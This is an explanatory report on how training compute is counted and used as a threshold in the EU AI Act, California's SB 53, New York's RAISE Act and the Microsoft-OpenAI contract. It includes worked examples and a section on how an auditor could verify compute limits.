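The Commission's rule on synthetic data (training data written by a model) follows a recital, or explanatory passage, in the AI Act that lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities that count towards the total. Erben and colleagues acknowledge the recital but recommend leaving out the compute used to generate data that other developers could reuse. They compare such data to text written by people, whose production is not counted, and argue that a company should not get a higher total for making its own data than for buying the same data.

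The European Commission exempts the compute used to generate synthetic data only if the data is publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Two models trained on identical data can therefore have different compute totals if one developer generated the data privately and the other found it on the web.

According to Epoch AI, generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's small model Phi-4 took computation equal to about 25 percent of the model's pre-training budget, an unusually high share. Microsoft generated the data with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most developers who use another company's model in this way can't count the operations accurately, because they don't know how many parameters it has. Microsoft could probably find out, since it licenses OpenAI's models.

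#### Abandoned runs

The European Commission, the Forum, and Erben and colleagues all leave out abandoned experiments. The Commission excludes research that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans" and failed attempts to generate synthetic data. In its example of the 100 samples, it counts the compute for all of them because the developer had to generate them all to find the 10 it used.

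None of the three specifically covers a run that crashes and restarts from a saved copy. Work done before the copy was saved is reflected in the final parameters and should count. Work done between the save and the crash is lost and arguably should not count, although it will appear in the chip records. Crashes probably change the total very little, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures every three hours lowered utilisation by about 1 percent when Meta trained Llama 3.

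#### Teacher models

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total, but the compute the teacher uses to provide the student with examples probably counts if those examples are private. When the teacher's output is specific to the student, Erben and colleagues also recommend excluding the teacher's training compute and counting the compute used to produce that output. If the two models train each other, Erben and colleagues would count the training compute of both.

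If the teacher's training compute is left out, the student's total can greatly understate what went into its abilities. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Including the teacher's whole training run can instead overstate the total. One teacher may have many students, and the teacher's full compute would count toward each of them, even one that had learned very little from it.

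#### Earlier and merged models

If a developer starts from the weights of an existing model, the European Commission counts the compute used to produce those weights, as does Epoch AI in its database. Under this rule, the total for an OpenAI model fine-tuned by Microsoft would include the compute from OpenAI's original training run. The Commission's guidelines set a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model, but a contract would have to address this case explicitly.

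The Commission also counts the compute used to train models that a developer later merges, for example by averaging their weights. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, trains two specialised copies with another 10²⁴ FLOP each, and merges them. Adding all the compute behind each copy gives 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this counts the base model's training twice. Erben and colleagues would count it once, for a total of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission does not discuss shared bases, but its rule is more naturally read as counting them once, because the operations happened only once.

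If a developer combines ten separate models of 10²⁵ FLOP each into a mixture of experts, the Commission's rule counts 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10²⁵ FLOP, because combining models may not create new abilities. They accept that regulators may have to change this approach if developers exploit it.

Developers also need to know which training counts towards the same model. The European Commission treats everything a developer does after the main pre-training run starts, including updates after release, as work on the same model. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a base model and then 5 × 10²³ to train each of three versions of it, for conversation, programming and medicine, each version has a total of 9.5 × 10²⁴, while the base and all three versions together come to 1.05 × 10²⁵. Under the general rule, each version would seem to have its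 own total, because the medical training adds nothing to the programming version, but the Commission's broad idea of a model favours the combined figure. The Frontier Model Forum counts each version separately and would require a report only on the best one in a given period, such as six months.

### One model above and below 10²⁵

A hypothetical model uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, 3 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10²⁴ for generating synthetic data. Two-thirds of the reinforcement learning compute goes into writing and scoring answers, and one-third into updating the parameters.

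| What the rule counts | Total | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Pre-training and synthetic data | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Pre-training and parameter changes in reinforcement learning | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Pre-training and all reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Everything | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Under the European Commission's rules, the total is most likely 1.2 × 10²⁵ if the synthetic data is private and 1.1 × 10²⁵ if it is public. Erben and colleagues would get 1.1 × 10²⁵ if other developers could reuse the data. Epoch AI, which adds pre-training to post-training and leaves out synthetic data, would also get 1.1 × 10²⁵. The Forum's principles do not determine which total to use.

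Measurement error can also change the result. If the developer estimates 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is accurate to within 30 percent, the true figure lies between 8.4 × 10²⁴ and 1.56 × 10²⁵. The developer would have to notify the Commission based on its estimate, even though the true total might be below the threshold.

The same choices would have the same proportional effect in a contract with a much higher threshold. The broadest count in this example is one and a half times the narrowest. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the leading developers increase theirs by half in about three and a half months. If Microsoft's compute grew at the same pace, it would reach OpenAI's limit a few months later under the narrowest count than under the broadest. The delay would be longer for models that depend more heavily on reinforcement learning.

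### Estimates by outsiders

Outsiders rarely have the information that either method needs. Epoch AI gives each model in its database a confidence label based on the least certain of its compute, parameter count and training data size. Each label corresponds to a 90 percent confidence interval. The table applies these intervals to an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Label | Error in either direction | Range for an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ |
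|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 6.5 × 10²³ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ |

All three ranges include 10²⁵. The label may exaggerate the uncertainty about compute if another figure is less certain, but an outsider generally needs a "confident" estimate above 3 × 10²⁵ to be reasonably sure that a model exceeds the European threshold. Epoch AI puts a question mark beside speculative estimates on its graphs, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, which relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

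When such reports are also missing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its test scores, using models with known compute to find how much usually goes with a given score. The estimate will be too high if the developer's methods are unusually efficient. If Suleyman's comparison is right, an outsider who assumed that Microsoft's methods were only as efficient as OpenAI's would overestimate the compute for MAI-Base-2 about fourfold.

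In 2020, OpenAI disclosed that training its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. Epoch AI used that figure to estimate the training compute at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming only the number format and 30 percent utilisation. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety.

Developers have a competitive reason to withhold parameter and token counts, because rivals could use them to see how a developer had divided its budget between a larger model and more data. Erben and colleagues note that developers may regard these details as proprietary and are usually less protective of their chip utilisation. Even so, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it analysed the growth of training compute. Disclosure is especially poor for reasoning models. In 2025, Erben and colleagues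 found that DeepSeek was the only leading developer of these models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute, and they had to rely partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies. They are confident that the companies keep careful records, since the runs cost so much.

Estimates of training compute vary widely even when the number of chips and the length of the run are known, as they are for MAI-Base-2. The estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP based on Ehsan's figures assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation. Utilisation between 20 and 60 percent gives a range of about 2.6 × 10²⁵ to 7.9 × 10²⁵. If Microsoft used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the central estimate doubles to just over 10²⁶. None of these figures includes post-training.

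## Compute thresholds in European and American law

Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP before post-training. That is above the main threshold in European law, but below the one in California and New York unless post-training roughly doubled the total. If Microsoft offers the model in Europe, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, though Microsoft can try to show otherwise. California and New York instead use compute to define which developers their laws cover. Two earlier federal rules used it to determine when a company had to report to the government or get an export licence, but the Trump administration had abandoned both by May 2025.

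| Rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, with separate figures for biology and clusters | Duty to report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10²⁶ operations | Licence needed to export the weights | Withdrawal announced in May 2025 |
| EU guidelines | 10²³ FLOP | Indication that a model is general-purpose | In use |
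| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Developer becomes a "frontier developer" | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Developer becomes a "frontier developer" | In force from January 2027 |

### Two withdrawn federal rules

President Biden's order of October 2023, published as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), contained three thresholds:

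- 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations for training models in general
- 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data
- 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster in one data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second

These figures were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce chose others. Developers of covered models had to report their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of covered clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

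An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 of them. At 40 percent utilisation, such a cluster would reach the general model threshold in 29 days and the biological one in 42 minutes. The biological threshold therefore covered projects far too small to need a reportable cluster. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

A week before that, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS, had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of some AI models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the control on weights applied to closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) adds that the count included later training such as fine-tuning. Under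 the rule, a developer could train at any scale in the United States and would need a licence only to send the weights abroad.

BIS gave exporters 120 days from publication to comply with most of the rule. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, that it would withdraw the rule, so the licensing system for weights never took effect in practice.

### The European presumption of systemic risk

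The AI Act sets two layers of duties for providers, the companies that put AI models on the European market. For every general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, providers must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, they also have the heavier duties of testing the models, reducing risks and reporting incidents.

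The Act sets no compute figure for the basic layer. The European Commission's guidelines give an indicative figure of 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language, images or video. A model above that figure is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model below it can be general-purpose. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that smaller or more efficient variants count as general-purpose if the larger model they came from did, so a provider can't avoid the basic duties by releasing only a small version of a large model.

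The Act itself sets the figure for the heavier layer, 10²⁵ FLOP. The legal test, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but other evidence can outweigh this presumption.

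#### Notification

Article 52, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission. The period starts when the model meets the threshold or when the provider learns that it will, whichever is earlier. Usually the provider learns this before the model meets the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, under the Act's recitals, providers are expected to know before training ends that they will exceed the threshold, because training takes so much planning.

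In the 60-day example for MAI-1-preview, the cluster passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 20. If a developer had planned such a run from the start, its two weeks to notify the Commission would have begun when it settled on the plan, possibly before training started, so it could not wait until day 34.

#### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge notes that these arguments must rest on the model's capabilities. Benchmark results would be suitable evidence, as would forecasts from smaller models trained in the same way. The heavier duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments, and if it finds them insufficient, the classification stands.

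The best candidate for an exception is a model from a developer with inefficient methods. A company might use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a level that the leading developers reach with 5 × 10²⁴. Its model would be above the threshold but score well below the most advanced models on ordinary benchmarks. A developer could make a similar argument for a narrowly trained model.

An early challenge is difficult because a provider that notifies the Commission before training has no finished model to test and has to argue from forecasts. Its case will be stronger after training, but by then it will have had to comply with the heavier duties for months.

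#### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

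The business-user criterion has little to do with compute. A small model that Microsoft built into its office software could meet it almost immediately, though the Commission would still have to weigh the other criteria. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons.

Designation partly answers the objection that a compute threshold misses dangerous models trained with little compute. It is slower than the presumption because the Commission must first notice the model and gather evidence about it. A provider below the threshold has no duty to report that it is training such a model.

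### Modified models and the one-third rule

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. It would be harsh to hold such a company responsible for an entire model after a few hours of fine-tuning, so the guidelines set a separate test. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the company does not know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for an original model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

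Suppose OpenAI trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Microsoft modifies it. A third of the original compute is 2 × 10²⁵.

| Compute for the modification | Microsoft knows OpenAI's figure | Microsoft cannot find or estimate the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | OpenAI remains the only provider | OpenAI remains the only provider |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | OpenAI remains the only provider | Microsoft becomes a provider |
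| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Microsoft becomes a provider | Microsoft becomes a provider |

In the middle row, Microsoft has more duties if it doesn't know how much compute went into the original model. This holds for any original model above 10²⁵ FLOP, because a third of its compute is always more than 3.3 × 10²⁴. The rule therefore gives companies that modify large models a reason to ask for the figure, and Microsoft is better placed than most to get it from OpenAI.

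When Microsoft becomes a provider in this example, it takes on the duties for a model with systemic risk, including notification. The basic duties, such as documentation and the summary of training data, apply only to its own changes.

A modification can also take a model over the threshold. If a company starts from an open model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 5 × 10²⁴, it has added more than a third of the original compute (2 × 10²⁴) and becomes the provider of the modified model. The combined total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the presumption of systemic risk applies to the modified model, though not to the original.

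The Commission expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold at first, but reinforcement learning is making this more likely. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training took about 20 percent of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, or a quarter of the compute used before post-training. Another company doing the same post-training on DeepSeek's base model would have fallen just short of the threshold, but would have crossed it if it had used 50 percent more compute.

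### European enforcement and changes to the threshold

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself, through the provider's interface or with access to the source code. It can require the provider to meet its duties or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Microsoft had revenue of about $282 billion in the year to June 2025, so its maximum fine would be roughly $8.5 billion.

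The Act lets providers cross 10²⁵ FLOP without penalty, but a provider that does so breaks the law if it fails to notify the Commission, withholds information or neglects the other duties that follow.

The threshold was unchanged in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, although other parts of the Act had been revised by then. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) still gave the same figure in October. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do so through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period.

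The Act does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down. Recital 111, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more developers cross a fixed threshold. That is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading developers.

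The European Commission's stated aim supports raising the threshold. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, the Commission explained that the threshold was meant "to capture the most advanced models", which at that time came from "a handful of companies". If the Commission still wants to single out the leaders, 10²⁵ is becoming too low. But a model that was dangerous in 2024 does not become safe because more advanced models now exist, so a regulator concerned with how dangerous a model is, rather than how it ranks, would have reason to leave the threshold alone or lower it.

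### California's frontier developers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many different tasks, if their training takes more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

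This definition settles two questions that remain open elsewhere. It clearly counts reinforcement learning, whereas in Europe this follows from the Commission's general rule. It also counts integer operations, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by avoiding floating-point arithmetic. But it does not mention synthetic data. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate its own training data could argue that it was still below the threshold.

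California's *SB 53* defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. It has no equivalent of Europe's one-third rule, so a company could use 9 × 10²⁵ operations to modify another company's frontier model and remain outside the law.

#### Duties and penalties

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

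A developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must then publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide the state with summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

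The California attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A company with a very large model and little revenue therefore has to report but does not face these fines. Few such companies exist because training a model that large costs so much, but a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything could be one.

Compute determines which developers must have a framework, but the developers decide most of what goes into it. Rijo explains that developers compare the results of dangerous-capability tests with thresholds they set themselves. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise cautiously. Developers must also publish their frameworks, which partly offsets this incentive because researchers and competitors can see when a developer has promised very little.

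#### Microsoft's position under SB 53

Microsoft easily meets the revenue test, so whether it is a large frontier developer depends on the size of its training runs. MAI-Base-2 alone probably does not qualify it, unless post-training was as large as pretraining or Microsoft used 8-bit arithmetic. Since intended compute also counts, Microsoft would come under the law when it began training a model planned to exceed 10²⁶ operations.

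#### Updating the definition

Under California's statute, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the definitions as "to be updated annually", but the threshold stays at 10²⁶ unless legislators pass an amendment. In Europe, the Commission can start the change itself.

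### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a narrower definition of a frontier model. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, a model had to take more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The original bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself used more than $5 million of compute.

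The cost test would have raised the effective compute threshold over time, so the law would gradually have stopped covering runs of a size it covered at first. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million, so $100 million would pay for about 1.4 × 10²⁶. If compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, $100 million would pay for about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations two years later.

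Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the cost test with California's two tiers, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and add duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

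The new definition has no separate rule for distilled models. A developer can now use a frontier model to train a smaller one with 10²⁵ operations, and New York will not treat the smaller model as a frontier model, no matter how much of the larger model's ability it acquires.

New York's amended RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It will take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes duties much like California's: developers must publish risk-management documents, file disclosures and report safety incidents. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) identifies incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight as the main differences from California's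 law.

| Provision | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue for extra duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Disclosure of ownership | Not required | Required of large developers |
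| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

When Hochul signed New York's original bill, she announced a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeated violations. Even that would be trivial for a company with Microsoft's revenue. The state laws rely more on publicity and on the risk that a false statement will lead to other lawsuits.

New York's main institutional difference is its regulator, the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The department has broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It could use them to specify how developers should count operations, which the compute definition leaves unclear. Changing the compute threshold would normally require new legislation.

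### The dispute over federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that Hochul signed the act during a debate over whether Congress should do so. Eight days earlier, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

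An executive order can't repeal a state law. SB 53 or the RAISE Act would lose its force only if Congress preempted it, the state repealed it or a court blocked it. In October 2026 Rijo still described the duties under SB 53 as current law.

OpenAI has proposed a federal system. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal specifies preemption of state law in much more detail than threshold definitions or methods of measurement. If Congress adopted it in that form, the states' 10²⁶ threshold could disappear before a federal one was ready. A federal law could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until regulators had defined which models they would cover.

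### Selecting models without a compute figure

Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that laws most commonly define frontier models by training compute. But in 2026 the US government intervened in several models without relying on a published compute threshold.

In May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST, its parent institute. Models are tested under this arrangement because their developers have signed agreements. In June the department used export-control law to pull two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from use worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. The Next Web's *the US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026) reports that officials also pressed OpenAI to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6, and that both sets of restrictions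 were later eased.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, complained to Fortune about "regulation without transparent or complete rules". If officials can act on evidence about a particular model, they don't have to wait for it to exceed a compute threshold, but developers can't tell in advance which models will attract attention. A threshold lets developers know in advance which models are covered, but officials must wait for a model to exceed it before they can act.

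#### Microsoft's proposal of December 2026

On 8 December 2026 Smith asked Congress to pass AI safety legislation in the first half of 2027. The accompanying white paper, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), calls for mandatory government testing of models at the "true frontier" before their release. Its executive summary calls these models "frontier-defining" and gives three reasons for testing them: their capabilities may be novel, their risks are less well understood, and government expertise and sensitive data are especially useful in testing them. It does not specify a compute threshold or another way to identify the models.

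These are good reasons to test a model, but they are not a legal definition. Testing may be the only way to learn whether a model's capabilities are novel, so somebody has to choose which models to test on other grounds. One option is the Frontier Model Forum's definition, which Rijo quotes. It covers a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A law could let developers compare their new models with a published list of older ones, then send those that scored higher to the government. This would probably cover more models than Microsoft intends, since several developers could pass last year's best model in the same month.

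Congress could instead use compute as an initial filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, and then use tests to identify which models are frontier-defining. A fixed compute threshold would not suit the proposal, because more and more models would exceed it without being near the frontier.

*Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft wants to exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the safety law it seeks, to spare smaller developers rules they could not meet. That reason does not apply to large companies such as Meta, which published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B and can afford a safety test. The exemption is also risky because a developer can't recall published weights if a danger emerges later.

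Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges*, notes that the testing requirement would also exclude models below the frontier and that Microsoft has not named the agency that could stop a release. Excluding those models would benefit Microsoft whenever its models trailed the best. But other parts of the plan would burden Microsoft, which is one of the largest cloud providers. For example, cloud providers would have to check the identity of customers who buy frontier-scale compute.

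The plan could also lead to a compute cap in public law. Smith wrote that lawmakers should consider limiting how much compute private companies use at the absolute frontier. Constantin quotes him telling CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 "maybe that compute should be in a national lab". The white paper presents limits on computing power as a late step, after demands for information, testing and safeguards. Smith would also bar private companies from letting AI improve itself autonomously with "unlimited compute". Congress would need to choose a number to turn either limit into law, and Smith has not suggested one.

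### The growing number of covered models

Rijo cites an Epoch AI count of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. They came from 12 developers, and the earliest was GPT-4, released in March 2023. He gives no exact count for 10²⁶ but writes that far fewer models are above it.

The table sets these counts beside the forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* and adds their ranges.

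| Threshold | Count in June 2025 | Central forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Far fewer | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Between March 2023 and June 2025, developers released slightly more than one model above 10²⁵ per month. To reach the central forecast, they would have to release about three a month until the end of 2028. The actual number could be higher than the public count, because developers often withhold the figures needed to estimate compute. But some counted models may never reach the European market, and the Commission may treat several versions of a model as one.

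Growth in the number of models above the thresholds has different consequences in Europe and the American states. In Europe, each new model above the threshold needs its own notification and risk assessment. In California and New York, a large developer can use one framework for all its frontier models, so its tenth model adds less work than its first. The number of developers matters more in those states, and it grows more slowly than the number of models.

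A threshold that moves with the largest training run would cover a much steadier number of models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 14 to 16 new models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. A government testing programme could manage that many, but the threshold would be more likely to miss models from efficient developers. If the largest run exceeded 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the rule would leave out MAI-Base-2, which Suleyman says performs about as well as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

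Raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would reduce the number of covered models only temporarily. On the central forecast, 81 models would exceed the new threshold by the end of 2028, more than twice as many as exceeded the old one in June 2025.

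## Checking, enforcing and changing a threshold in a contract

The European Commission can demand a developer's records, examine its models and fine it, but OpenAI has only the powers over Microsoft that their contract gives it. For the October 2025 condition to bind Microsoft in practice, the companies had to settle how to count compute, what records Microsoft must keep and share, who may audit them, who decides a dispute and what happens after a breach. Technology licences have standard terms for all of this, but nothing public shows which apply to the compute thresholds.

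| Element | Usual form in technology licences | Public evidence for the compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the count | A schedule of definitions, often with a worked example | None |
| Records | A duty to keep records for some years and report at intervals | None |
| Auditor | An independent firm bound to confidentiality | None |
| Disputes | Talks between executives, then an expert, arbitrators or a court | None; the announced expert panel verifies only AGI |
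| Remedy | Damages, an injunction or termination | None |

Microsoft and OpenAI summarised the new terms in eleven bullet points, so the empty column is weak evidence of what the contract contains. Lawyers are unlikely to have left remedies out of a deal this large. They may have relied on general terms that cover every kind of breach, but those terms would not settle how to count operations.

### Records and audits

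A patent owner that earns a fee on every unit sold can't see the licensee's sales, so the licence usually requires the licensee to keep sales records for several years and let an independent accountant inspect them, perhaps once a year with a month's notice. The accountant tells the patent owner only whether the payments were correct. If they fell short by more than an agreed margin, often 5 percent, the licensee also pays for the audit.

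Microsoft's volume-licensing contracts have long allowed it to send auditors to its own customers. A customer whose unlicensed use reached 5 percent had to pay for the audit and buy the missing licences at 125 percent of the list price.

A 5 percent margin would be far too tight for compute. Erben and colleagues found that the two main counting methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so Microsoft and OpenAI could both count honestly and still disagree about a breach. They could avoid this by specifying one method in the contract. They could also require Microsoft to notify OpenAI of any planned run that would reach, for example, half the limit.

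The publicly known disclosure duties are ones OpenAI owes to Microsoft. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the partnership from December 2023 to March 2025. Its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) says Microsoft "benefits from disclosure obligations" that OpenAI must meet. The CMA removed the details at the companies' request and mentioned no matching duty for Microsoft.

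Microsoft also learns about OpenAI's compute by hosting it. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It quotes a cloud company that called its partnership a "crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure. FTC staff withheld the company's name, as they did for most of the internal documents they quote. OpenAI, as a customer, sees the machines it rents from Microsoft but not the ones Microsoft uses for itself.

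OpenAI has some other sources of information. The FTC staff found that at least one partnership provided for employees to work inside the other company, and a company in the study called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. OpenAI engineers placed at Microsoft might notice a very large training run. Press reports can also help. Anyone could estimate the compute for MAI-Base-2 once Ehsan had reported the number of chips and the length of the run. If Microsoft trained a model quietly and kept it for internal research, OpenAI would have to rely on what Microsoft chose or was obliged to disclose.

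### What an outside auditor could verify

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁷ FLOP, the lowest of the illustrative totals for the October 2025 condition. On H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation, reaching it takes:

10²⁷ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 7 × 10⁸ chip-hours

The run would take 300,000 chips about 97 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the cluster needs 420 megawatts and the run uses roughly a terawatt-hour of electricity. A project of this size is hard to hide from an auditor who can visit the sites.

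Electricity records are most useful for ruling out a breach. Even at their full rated speed, the chips would need about 280 million chip-hours and 390 gigawatt-hours to reach the threshold with 16-bit arithmetic. If a site with these chips used less electricity than that during the period in question, no such run took place there. Newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, so the auditor would have to know which chip models were installed. High consumption proves little, because answering users' questions also uses electricity.

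To find out what the chips were doing, the auditor needs the logs of the software that assigns work to them. These show which team used how many chips and for how long. Microsoft writes the logs, but the auditor can compare them with the meters. If Microsoft deleted a training run from the logs, thousands of chips would appear idle there while the meters showed them drawing full power.

| Evidence | What an auditor could learn | Main gap |
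|---|---|---|
| Electricity records | The most work a site could have done | Training and other uses look alike |
| Chip purchases and inventory | The highest possible speed | Chips rented from other companies |
| Job logs | Chip-hours for each team and project | Microsoft controls the logs |
| Training logs and saved copies of the model | Tokens processed, and the order of the work | Exposes Microsoft's methods |
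| Code, plans and emails | Use of OpenAI's methods, and the project's aim | Needs judgment as well as measurement |

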